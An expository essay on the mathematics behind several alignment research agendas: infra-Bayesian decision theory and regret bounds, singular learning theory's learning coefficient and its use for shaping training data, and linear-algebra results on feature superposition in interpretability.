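Suppose a bet pays £1 if the ball is black. Its expected value is lowest, at £0.75, when there are 25 red balls. A Bayesian who considers every number of red balls from 0 to 25 equally likely expects 12.5 and values the bet at £0.875. Given a choice between the bet and a sure payment of £0.80, the Bayesian takes the bet, but an infra-Bayesian takes the payment because they choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. This is the minimax rule, which minimises the maximum expected loss.

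Suppose a ball is either red or black, and the probability of red is known only to be between 0 and 0.25. A £1 bet on red has a worst-case value of zero and a £1 bet on black has a worst-case value of £0.75, so the two values add up to £0.75 instead of £1. No single distribution can produce this, but people often behave this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes an example called the Ellsberg paradox. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has an unknown mix of the two. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the unknown urn the same as one on black, and value both below bets on the known urn. A Bayesian who values the two colours equally must value each bet at $50. Somebody who thinks the probability of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses the minimax rule values each bet on that urn at $40.

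Requiring the set to be convex means adding mixtures of the distributions already in it. This never changes the worst case, because the expected value under a mixture of two distributions lies between the values under each.

The rule can also protect an agent from an opponent that can predict it. In Gelb's example, Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each has a 50% chance of "yes", and a player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his guess has no influence on the correct answer, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega can predict both Bob's guesses and the correct answers. If the correct answers are independent, Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he gets wrong. He loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). An infra-Bayesian whose credal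 set covers every way Omega might choose the question refuses to bet.

### Regret, and an objection to the mixture

What happens to an agent depends on what it does, so a hypothesis has to assign a credal set to each policy. Such a hypothesis is called a law. A policy's regret under a law is the highest worst-case value that any policy has under that law, minus the policy's own worst-case value.

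Suppose an agent bets each day on the colour of a ball drawn from a new urn of 100 red and black balls, winning £1 if it is right. Under one law, every urn has at most 25 red balls, and under another, every urn has at most 25 black balls. An agent that knew the first law was true would bet on black and expect at least 75 pence a day. An agent that doesn't know which law is true can bet on whichever colour has come up more often. Under the first law, each draw is red with probability at most 0.25 whatever has happened before, so the chance that red is ahead after *n* draws shrinks exponentially with *n*. The agent's total regret therefore stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. It never learns how many red balls tomorrow's urn will hold, and that number may not follow any pattern.

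If an agent also has a prior over laws, its infra-regret is the average of its regrets under each law, weighted by the prior. One reader found this strange, because the agent assigns probabilities to the laws but assumes the worst within each one. Kosoy replied that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in ordinary reinforcement learning. Her papers bound the regret for every law and use no prior. One could also use a credal set over the laws, which includes both approaches as special cases.

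The reader then asked how to justify probabilities for laws when the exact truth is outside all the hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the agent could start with a prior over hypotheses too complex to use, and replace each with a simpler law that describes it coarsely. The prior also gives less weight to complex laws, which take longer to learn. I find this second, practical reason easier to accept, because a bound on the average regret also limits the regret under each law. If a law has a prior probability of 1%, the regret under it is at most 100 times the average.

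Pathak had instead expected credal sets to be sets of priors over fully specified environments. That would not solve the original problem, because the true environment would still have to be one of those specified.

Another reader questioned worst-case reasoning itself, because people don't plan their day around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds, and because an agent whose hypotheses leave out some possibilities doesn't know the real worst case. The second objection is weaker than it looks, since a law only has to be true and can leave most of the world undescribed. But a law that describes too little gives no useful guarantee, and one sceptic suspects that useful laws would need to be as impossibly detailed as Bayesian hypotheses. Nobody has settled this for realistic environments.

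Irreversible actions, which *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) calls traps, also remain a problem, as in Kosoy's two-door example. Replacing distributions with credal sets cannot remove this problem, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a law.

### Why updating needs an extra number

Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating one. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), where Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym, give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

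- **Copy:** the agent earns 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reverse heads:** if the coin shows tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails". This has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side shown has a worst case of 0.25.

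Now the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember that the tails branch contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When these contributions are added, saying "tails" again has a worst case of 0.5, while saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25.

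The theory therefore attaches a weight and an offset to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the result as a pair (*λμ*, *b*), which gives a reward function *f* the value

*λ* E_*μ*[*f*] + *b*.

After an observation, the agent keeps the part of *μ* consistent with it, adds the expected reward from the rest to *b*, and rescales. A set of such pairs with suitable properties is an infradistribution. A credal set is the case where every weight is 1 and every offset is 0. With only one pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes's rule.

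### Where the advanced mathematics comes in

The examples so far have finitely many outcomes, so sums are enough. An agent that acts forever produces an infinite history, which requires measure theory. When somebody tosses a fair coin forever, each sequence has probability zero, so adding up these probabilities gives nothing useful. Measure theory starts with events that depend on only finitely many tosses, such as "the first three are heads", which has probability 1/8. It then extends these probabilities to events such as "half the tosses are heads in the long run".

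Proving that a best policy exists requires topology. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on day *n* earns 1 − 1/*n*. Waiting another day always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. As *n* grows, the policy "press on day *n*" agrees with "never press" for longer, yet its value approaches 1 while the value of never pressing is 0, so value is not a continuous function of the policy. If the agent discounts a reward on day *n* by a factor of 0.9^*n*, the values approach 0, which matches the value of never pressing, and the best policy is to press on day 4.

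The general proof uses the same idea. With finitely many actions and observations, the set of policies is compact, which here means that every infinite list of policies contains a sublist that converges to some policy. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum, so the remaining step is to prove that the worst-case value is continuous.

Convex analysis relates a credal set to the worst-case expected values of bets. In the urn example, the worst-case values of £0.75 for black and £0 for red imply that the probability of red is between 0 and 0.25. More generally, if a distribution lies outside a closed, convex set, some bet has a lower expected value under that distribution than under every member of the set. So the worst-case values of all possible bets determine the set. For infinite histories, the distributions lie in an infinite-dimensional space, where "closed" can have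 several meanings, and proving the same fact requires functional analysis.

### Regret bounds for bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and its choices don't change any lasting state. This avoids infinite histories and traps, so bandits are a natural place to start proving regret bounds.

Kosoy describes a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Standard stochastic bandit methods assume that each timing has a fixed reward distribution. Adversarial bandit methods allow change, but with infinitely many possible timings they need the reward to depend on the timing in a regular way. Kosoy's agent assumes only that the average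 total number of trips is some unknown constant. Its regret is the gap between its results and the best that one fixed timing could guarantee.

Her algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the data so far. It picks the law whose best arm has the highest worst-case reward, and plays that arm until the average outcome allows it to shrink the set substantially. Then it picks again. The agent does well if the arm yields at least that worst-case reward on average, and otherwise it gets evidence against the law it picked.

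Kosoy proved that regret over *N* rounds grows roughly as √*N*, so regret per round falls towards zero. Regret grows only logarithmically if there is a positive gap, which means that whenever a wrong law would lead the agent to a worse arm, its predictions about that arm are wrong by at least some fixed amount. The outcomes are not independent, because the environment may react to the past, so the proof needs a version of the law of large numbers for dependent data. The proof also assumes that each law consists of linear equations about average outcomes. Inequalities, such as "at most 25 red", often lead to poor bounds when they constrain the expected reward.

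*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to any class of laws and to tasks with several steps. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret an agent must risk on hypotheses that its observations don't yet distinguish. For the linear problem, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. For tasks with finitely many states, the regret over *T* episodes grows roughly as √*T*, compared with *T*^(2/3) in earlier work. Ignoring other factors, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million episodes. Part of the method imitates a prediction market, much as logical induction does. However, the algorithms are not computationally efficient.

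Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle. The arms and outcomes each form a ball, the rewards are linear, and each law is a set of linear equations. Their learner stores its information as an ellipsoid, which it enlarges whenever the average outcome falls too far outside it. Choosing an arm means maximising a minimum, and they use convex duality to turn this into a single maximisation that a known algorithm solves in polynomial time. The regret is again about √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak mostly proved a weaker *T*^(2/3) bound, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it.

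Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true law is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. A contributor to this line of work needs linear algebra, convex optimisation, probability inequalities and some complexity theory, but little of the topology above.

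### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems in May 2026. They made it practical by storing only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner. When the set contained a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In one test, the first of two arms paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents, but each of those had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the permitted range. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

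Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If the predictor's accuracy is *α*, taking one box earns 10*α* on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*α*, so taking one is better when *α* is above 0.55. The agent switched between the two choices at this threshold. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test covered its decision rule but not its learning.

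The trap experiment also involved learning. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, while each Bayesian agent had a prior probability for it. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

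| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with a correct prior, and much worse in safe worlds. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10. Given those figures, a Bayesian that knew which arm gave the higher reward would still avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. So a moderately cautious prior might have protected it about as well. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in the bandit theorems.

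### Which introduction to read

One informal introduction is written at the level of a high-school probability class. It concentrates on calculations and has exercises with answers, though it was posted unfinished, with a warning about mistakes and gaps. It suits a reader who wants to compute worst-case values and updates before seeing any proofs.

The original sequence by Diffractor and Vanessa is much more demanding. They warned from the start that it had "the math textbook issue": its new concepts build on one another and take more than one sitting to absorb. They later added a note that they no longer recommend it as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not design it for teaching. It still contains some results not available elsewhere.

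They now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which explains the motivation, then ordinary reinforcement learning, then the infra-Bayesian version. It uses only credal sets for simplicity and puts the harder proofs in separate posts, but readers still need to be comfortable with limits, continuity and compactness. Readers more interested in regret bounds could go next to Kosoy's thesis, which reviews ordinary bandits before introducing credal sets. Her reading list for the whole agenda covers far more. Some researchers describe imprecise probability using category theory, but none of the bandit results above requires it.

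## Do you need algebraic geometry for singular learning theory?

You can apply singular learning theory to real neural networks and follow its main ideas without algebraic geometry, but proving new theorems usually requires some. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to describe Bayesian learning. Unlike infra-Bayesianism, most of its theorems assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, but they don't assume that each hypothesis has only one setting of the parameters.

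### Why counting parameters fails

Suppose a tiny network with weights *a* and *b* predicts *abx* from an input *x*, with some Gaussian noise. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, 6*x*. Large networks have many such redundancies. For example, in a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

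Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix describes how fast the model's distribution changes as the parameters move. At the true parameters, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of *K*, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the distribution unchanged, the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero and is degenerate.

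Suppose the true function of the tiny network is zero. Then *K*(*a*, *b*) = *a*²*b*², up to a constant factor, and all the second derivatives are zero at (0, 0). The matrix therefore has rank zero there, but changing both weights still changes the function, so rank is the wrong measure of the number of effective parameters.

The failure matters because statisticians use the number of parameters to penalise complexity. A model's free energy, *F*ₙ, is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to *n* data points, with that probability averaged over the prior. For a regular model with *d* parameters, it is roughly *n* times the lowest average loss, plus (*d*/2) log *n*. The second term comes from a Gaussian integral. With one parameter and *K* = *w*², the integral of e^(−*nw*²) is √(π/*n*), and minus its logarithm is ½ log *n* plus a constant. Each additional parameter adds ½ log *n*.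 Along a flat direction the integrand doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so a flat direction adds no log *n* term.

Watanabe's formula covers both cases. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give it for the region around a parameter setting *w*\* that minimises the loss:

*F*ₙ = *nL*ₙ(*w*\*) + *λ* log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + terms that stay bounded.

Here *L*ₙ is the average loss on the data, *λ* is the learning coefficient and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model, *λ* is *d*/2 and *m* is 1.

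### The coefficient as a volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define *λ* by measuring how much room there is near a solution. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks,

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* *ε*^*λ* (log 1/*ε*)^(*m*−1)

for some constant *c*. If *m* is 1, halving *ε* divides the volume by 2^*λ*, so it takes *λ* more bits to specify a good enough parameter.

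For the regular case *K* = *a*² + *b*², the region is a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. For *K* = *a*²*b*², take *a* and *b* between 0 and 1 and write *t* for √*ε*. The condition is *ab* < *t*. When *a* is below *t*, every *b* satisfies it, and when *a* is larger, *b* must be below *t*/*a*. The area is therefore

*V*(*ε*) = *t* + ∫ₜ¹ (*t*/*a*) d*a* = *t*(1 + log(1/*t*)) = √*ε* (1 + ½ log(1/*ε*)).

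The power of *ε* is ½ and there is one logarithmic factor, so *λ* = ½ and *m* = 2. At *ε* = 0.0001, this region covers 5.6% of the square, while the quarter-disc for *a*² + *b*² covers 0.008%. Halving *ε* from there requires another 0.41 bits, which is still well below the limit of 0.5 because the logarithm changes slowly.

With a million data points, the complexity penalty is 13.8 in the regular model and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 in the singular one. At most points where *a*²*b*² is zero, only one weight is zero. These points also have *λ* = ½, but *m* = 1, so the posterior favours the crossing point at (0, 0) over them only through the small log log *n* term.

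### What Hironaka's theorem does

The coefficient *λ* is easy to find when *K* is a product of powers. Each factor *u*^*k* gives the number 1/*k*. *λ* is the smallest of these numbers, and *m* is how many factors tie for smallest. For *a*²*b*², both factors give ½, so *λ* is ½ and *m* is 2. For *a*²*b*⁴, *λ* is ¼ and *m* is 1.

Most functions, even *a*² + *b*², are not products of powers. But substituting *a* = *u* and *b* = *uv* turns *a*² + *b*² into *u*²(1 + *v*²). The factor 1 + *v*² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the coefficient. The substitution also multiplies areas by |*u*|. When the area factor contains *u*^*h*, the number to use is (*h* + 1)/*k*. Here *h* = 1 and *k* = 2, which gives 1, as before. Geometers call this substitution a blow-up because it replaces the origin with a line of points, one for each direction of approach.

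Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that something similar always works for real analytic functions, meaning those that equal their Taylor series near each point. Near any zero of such a function, some change of variables turns the function and the area factor each into a product of powers times something that is never zero. This result, called resolution of singularities, lets Watanabe split the free-energy integral into finitely many pieces, each about as easy as the *a*²*b*² example. The piece with the smallest coefficient dominates. The result also implies that *λ* is always rational.

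Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a suitable change of variables exists, but finding one explicitly is difficult. Someone who only wants to understand the free energy formula can accept the theorem without studying its proof.

### Estimating the coefficient on a real network

Lau and colleagues estimate *λ* by letting the weights wander randomly near their trained values *w*\*, with low-loss settings more likely, and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

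estimate = *nβ* × (average of *L*ₙ(*w*) − *L*ₙ(*w*\*)), where *β* = 1/log *n*.

A one-parameter example shows why this works. If the loss is *w*² and the weights follow a distribution proportional to e^(−*nβw*²), the average of *w*² is 1/(2*nβ*), and the estimate is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, the estimate is ¼. For large networks, the sampler takes small gradient steps on batches of data, adds noise, and pulls the weights back towards *w*\*. Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step.

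Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true coefficients are known. When they trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most training losses fell to almost zero.

According to *Learning coefficient estimation the details*, people can use the software library without knowing all the details of the method. They do need enough statistics to tell whether the sampler has worked. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) compared estimates with exact values for small polynomial networks, and the estimates were between 9.7% and 75.2% too low. The method is sensitive to sampler settings and the paper used one fixed choice, so careful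 tuning might have given better estimates. The error tended to grow with depth, so comparisons between networks of different depths could also mislead.

### Following the theory and extending it

You can follow singular learning theory with basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus. One popular online introduction requires only these and explicitly says that readers need no algebraic geometry. *Singular Learning Theory*, a short reference entry, lists Watanabe's 2009 and 2018 textbooks, which are the standard references, along with several master's theses. The 2009 book is much harder because it develops the algebraic geometry.

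A 2026 paper by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues is an example of what new results require. It gives an algorithm that finds *λ* exactly for two-parameter models whose *K* can be replaced by an equivalent polynomial. The algorithm plots each term as a point whose coordinates are the term's exponents. It then draws the lower-left boundary of the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal crosses this boundary at (*δ*, *δ*) and the variables are well chosen, then *λ* = 1/*δ*. For *a*²*b*², the diagonal crosses at the corner (2, 2), so *λ* = ½.

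Choosing the variables is the hard part. In the simplest example from Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, the polynomial is (*x* + *y*)² + 2*x*⁴ + *y*⁴. Expanding the squared bracket gives terms with exponents (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which suggest that *λ* is 1, but this is wrong because the bracket is zero along the whole line *y* = −*x*. The algorithm detects the problem and substitutes *s* = *x* + *y*. The leading terms are then *s*² + 3*x*⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4), and the diagonal crosses it at 4/3, so *λ* is ¾. They also proved a limit on how many substitutions are ever necessary. When they stacked five copies of this layer, squaring the values in between, *λ* fell to 3/124, which makes the deeper network much simpler by this measure.

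Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves a bound based on a procedure for selecting items. Each item's size is a power in the activation function's Taylor series. The number of weights into the surplus neurons limits the total size of the items selected, and the number of weights out of them limits their number. The procedure takes the smallest items first and may take a fraction of an item.

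Suppose a network has one input, three tanh neurons and one output, and the true function is zero. The series for tanh has the exponents 1, 3, 5 and so on. The bound on 2*λ* is the number of these exponents, taken in order and allowing a fraction of the last, that add up to the number of neurons. Here, all of the first exponent and two-thirds of the second add up to 3, so 2*λ* is at most 5/3. That makes *λ* at most 5/6, compared with 3 for a regular model with six parameters. The bound agrees with the known values for networks with one input. The proof uses explicit changes of variables and the inverse function theorem, so a reader who is good at multivariable analysis and knows about blow-ups could probably follow it.

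Other work needs more geometry. The functions that a polynomial network can express form a geometric object, and *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows that *λ* does not always fall at this object's singular points. It falls at a cusp, but it can keep its usual value where smooth sheets of functions merely cross, because each sheet has its own parameter settings and *λ* depends only on what happens near one setting at a time.

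*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that raise each neuron's value to a fixed power. At some settings of the weights, small changes to them can move the network's function in fewer independent directions than usual. The paper proves that when the power is high enough, these are exactly the settings where at least one neuron is inactive or redundant. The proof uses Mason's theorem, a version of the abc conjecture for polynomials. However, the required power is far from practice: with three layers of weights and at most ten neurons per layer, it must be above 72,900. The paper also doesn't calculate *λ*, although it is closely related to the number of independent directions.

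### The case for alignment

The main advocates of applying the theory to alignment are Timaeus, a research organisation, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who trained in algebraic geometry. Murfet at first thought the theory had no use for alignment, and he explains why he changed his mind in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

Developers align models largely by adjusting their training data. Some patterns explain more of that data than others, and the patterns behind general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, may become more firmly established in a model than those developers add to make it behave well. In unfamiliar situations, the model could then stop behaving well but keep its abilities. To prevent this, developers would need to know which internal structures their data will produce.

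The free energy formula suggests how data could determine structure. Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than another, but a coefficient 5 higher. Ignoring the smaller terms, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until 0.01*n* exceeds 5 log *n*, at about 4,200 data points, and the more accurate one after that. If the losses are equal, the learner prefers the solution with the lower coefficient. Changing the data can change the coefficients, and therefore the preferred solution.

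Wang and Murfet tested this on small transformers that judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. They left out of the training data all strings, such as "))((", that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A model could then get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them. Among 100 models trained on the original data, the mean accuracy on these strings was 0.310, and most models counted brackets.

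The researchers measured how giving more weight to each training string would change each solution's coefficient. Some strings were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Adding more of these raised the nesting solution's coefficient and hardly affected the counting solution's. As predicted, all 100 models retrained on this data learned to count, with a mean accuracy of 0.004.

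A second dataset, meant to favour nesting, raised the mean accuracy to 0.497. Wang and Murfet had chosen its strings to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but both coefficients fell, and the nesting solution's fell further.

This is good evidence that the coefficient can guide the choice of training data in a small model with two known solutions. The coefficient will be harder to use in a large language model, where nobody can list the possible solutions. The argument also assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, although their results support it.

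### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks perform well on new data. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict badly, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits predicts well. According to the theory, learners come to prefer low learning coefficients, but Skalse objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function.

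His example is a polynomial of degree four. Its constant term is one parameter, its *x* coefficient is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for *x*⁴. He claims that complicated solutions such as *x*⁴ have a lower *λ* here than the constant function 1. But if the data determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ in either case, so both solutions have *λ* = 5/2 and differ only in multiplicity.

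Skalse's general point is still correct. In the one-parameter model (1 − *w*³)*x*⁴, a more complicated function has a lower coefficient *λ* than a simpler one. At *w* = 0 the function is *x*⁴, *K* grows like *w*⁶, and *λ* is 1/6. At *w* = 1 the function is zero, *K* grows like (*w* − 1)², and *λ* is ½.

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet agreed that such models exist, but said that *λ* measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular model, not how simple the function itself is. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all, though it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" his criticism. Murfet accepted that some introductions had given readers the wrong impression. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of them, called the polynomial example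 pathological. Skalse agreed, and both expect low values of *λ* to go with simplicity in real networks.

Murfet and Skalse still disagree about where to look for an explanation. Murfet thinks the theory makes progress by reducing the second puzzle to the question of why networks have low coefficients on natural data. Skalse would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly. He argues that simple functions occupy far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones, so a random parameter setting that fits the data probably gives a simple function. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies in a comment that this research could itself count as singular learning theory, since it is about learning in singular models.

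Another objection is that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Murfet told AXRP that the bounded terms in the formula have a noticeable effect at the scale of his experiments. This is a serious problem for predicting a network's behaviour from the formula alone, but it matters less for researchers who estimate the coefficient during training and check whether it changes when the network's behaviour does. Skalse and Murfet both expect the theory to be useful for understanding sudden changes of this kind.

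## Which mathematics underlies the interpretation of neural networks?

The learning coefficient measures how complex a trained network is, but not what the network represents. Interpretability researchers study these representations, mostly with linear algebra: inner products, projections and least-squares regression. Proving how many concepts a network can store also requires high-dimensional probability, but researchers who only run experiments usually don't need it.

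### Features as directions

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector *h* is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' strengths:

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ.

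If the directions have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the inner product of *h* with *a*₁ is exactly *z*₁. But a space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored the idea that networks store more than *d* features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 1 along one adds 0.1 to the reading of the feature stored along the other.

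Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which either superposition or a simple rotation could explain. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap between directions, not by the behaviour of neurons.

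### How many directions fit

Take vectors with *d* entries, each +1/√*d* or −1/√*d* according to the toss of a fair coin. Every such vector has length 1. The cosine between two of them is the average of *d* random signs, so it is typically about 1/√*d*, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a much larger value:

P(|cosine| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−*dε*²/2).

For *d* = 4,096 and *ε* = 0.1, this is less than 3 in a billion. *N* vectors form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. This sum is below *N*²e^(−*dε*²/2), which is at most 1 when *N* is at most e^(*dε*²/4). So there is a set of about 28,000 (e^10.24) directions in which every pair has a cosine below 0.1. Raising the limit to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and increases the number of directions to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

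Linear algebra shows that random directions are, on average, nearly as close to orthogonal as possible. The matrix of inner products of *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to *N*, and at most *d* of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least *N*²/*d*, and so do the squares of the entries. For 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors must be at least 0.0144, compared with 0.0156 for random vectors.

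### Reading several features at once

Interference accumulates when several features are active. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 100,000 features, each with a strength between −1 and 1. The argument above gives directions with cosines below about 0.106. In the worst case, each active feature adds that much error to a reading, so the error is guaranteed to stay below 0.5 only if at most four features are active.

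Usually the errors have different signs and largely cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) bounds the chance that any reading is wrong by more than *ε* when *k* of *m* features are active. Without noise, this chance is at most 2*m*e^(−*dε*²/(2*k*)) for any fixed input when the directions are chosen at random. In the same example, 30 features can be active with a 99% chance that every reading is off by at most 0.5. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*². This is reassuring for typical inputs, but less so for inputs an adversary has searched for.

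In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the worst case cannot be much better. If one fixed linear probe per feature has to work for every combination of *k* active features, the layer needs roughly *k*² log *m* dimensions, up to a factor of log *k*. Proving this is difficult because a probe may point in a different direction from its feature, so showing that features overlap is not enough.

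Their proof puts each probe's response to each feature in a matrix with rank at most *d* and diagonal entries near 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. The same holds for any large subset of the features. Every large subset therefore contains an edge in the graph that joins two features whenever one interferes with the other's probe. By Turán's theorem, this graph has many edges, so some probe responds to many wrong features. Activating those that push its reading in the same direction makes the error too large. A reader needs some graph theory to follow this proof and concentration inequalities to follow Vompa's bound.

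### Compressed sensing and sparse autoencoders

Nonlinear methods can read more features from the same space. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature could have produced this vector alone at strength 1, but so could the first at strength 0.6 and the second at 0.8. The absolute strengths add up to 1 in the first explanation and 1.4 in the second. Choosing the explanation with the smaller total selects the sparse one, which has fewer active features.

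Compressed sensing is the theory of when a few active features can be recovered from fewer dimensions than there are features. Candès, Tao and Donoho showed in the 2000s that roughly *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to recover every combination of *k* active features out of *m* exactly, if the features' directions are suitable, as random directions usually are. Spreading the directions out is not enough. Three directions at 120° in a plane are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero, so no method can distinguish all three features being equally active from none being active.

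These results assume that the directions are known, and in a trained network they are not. Sparse coding is the harder problem of finding both the directions and the strengths from examples. A sparse autoencoder tackles it with a small extra network. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

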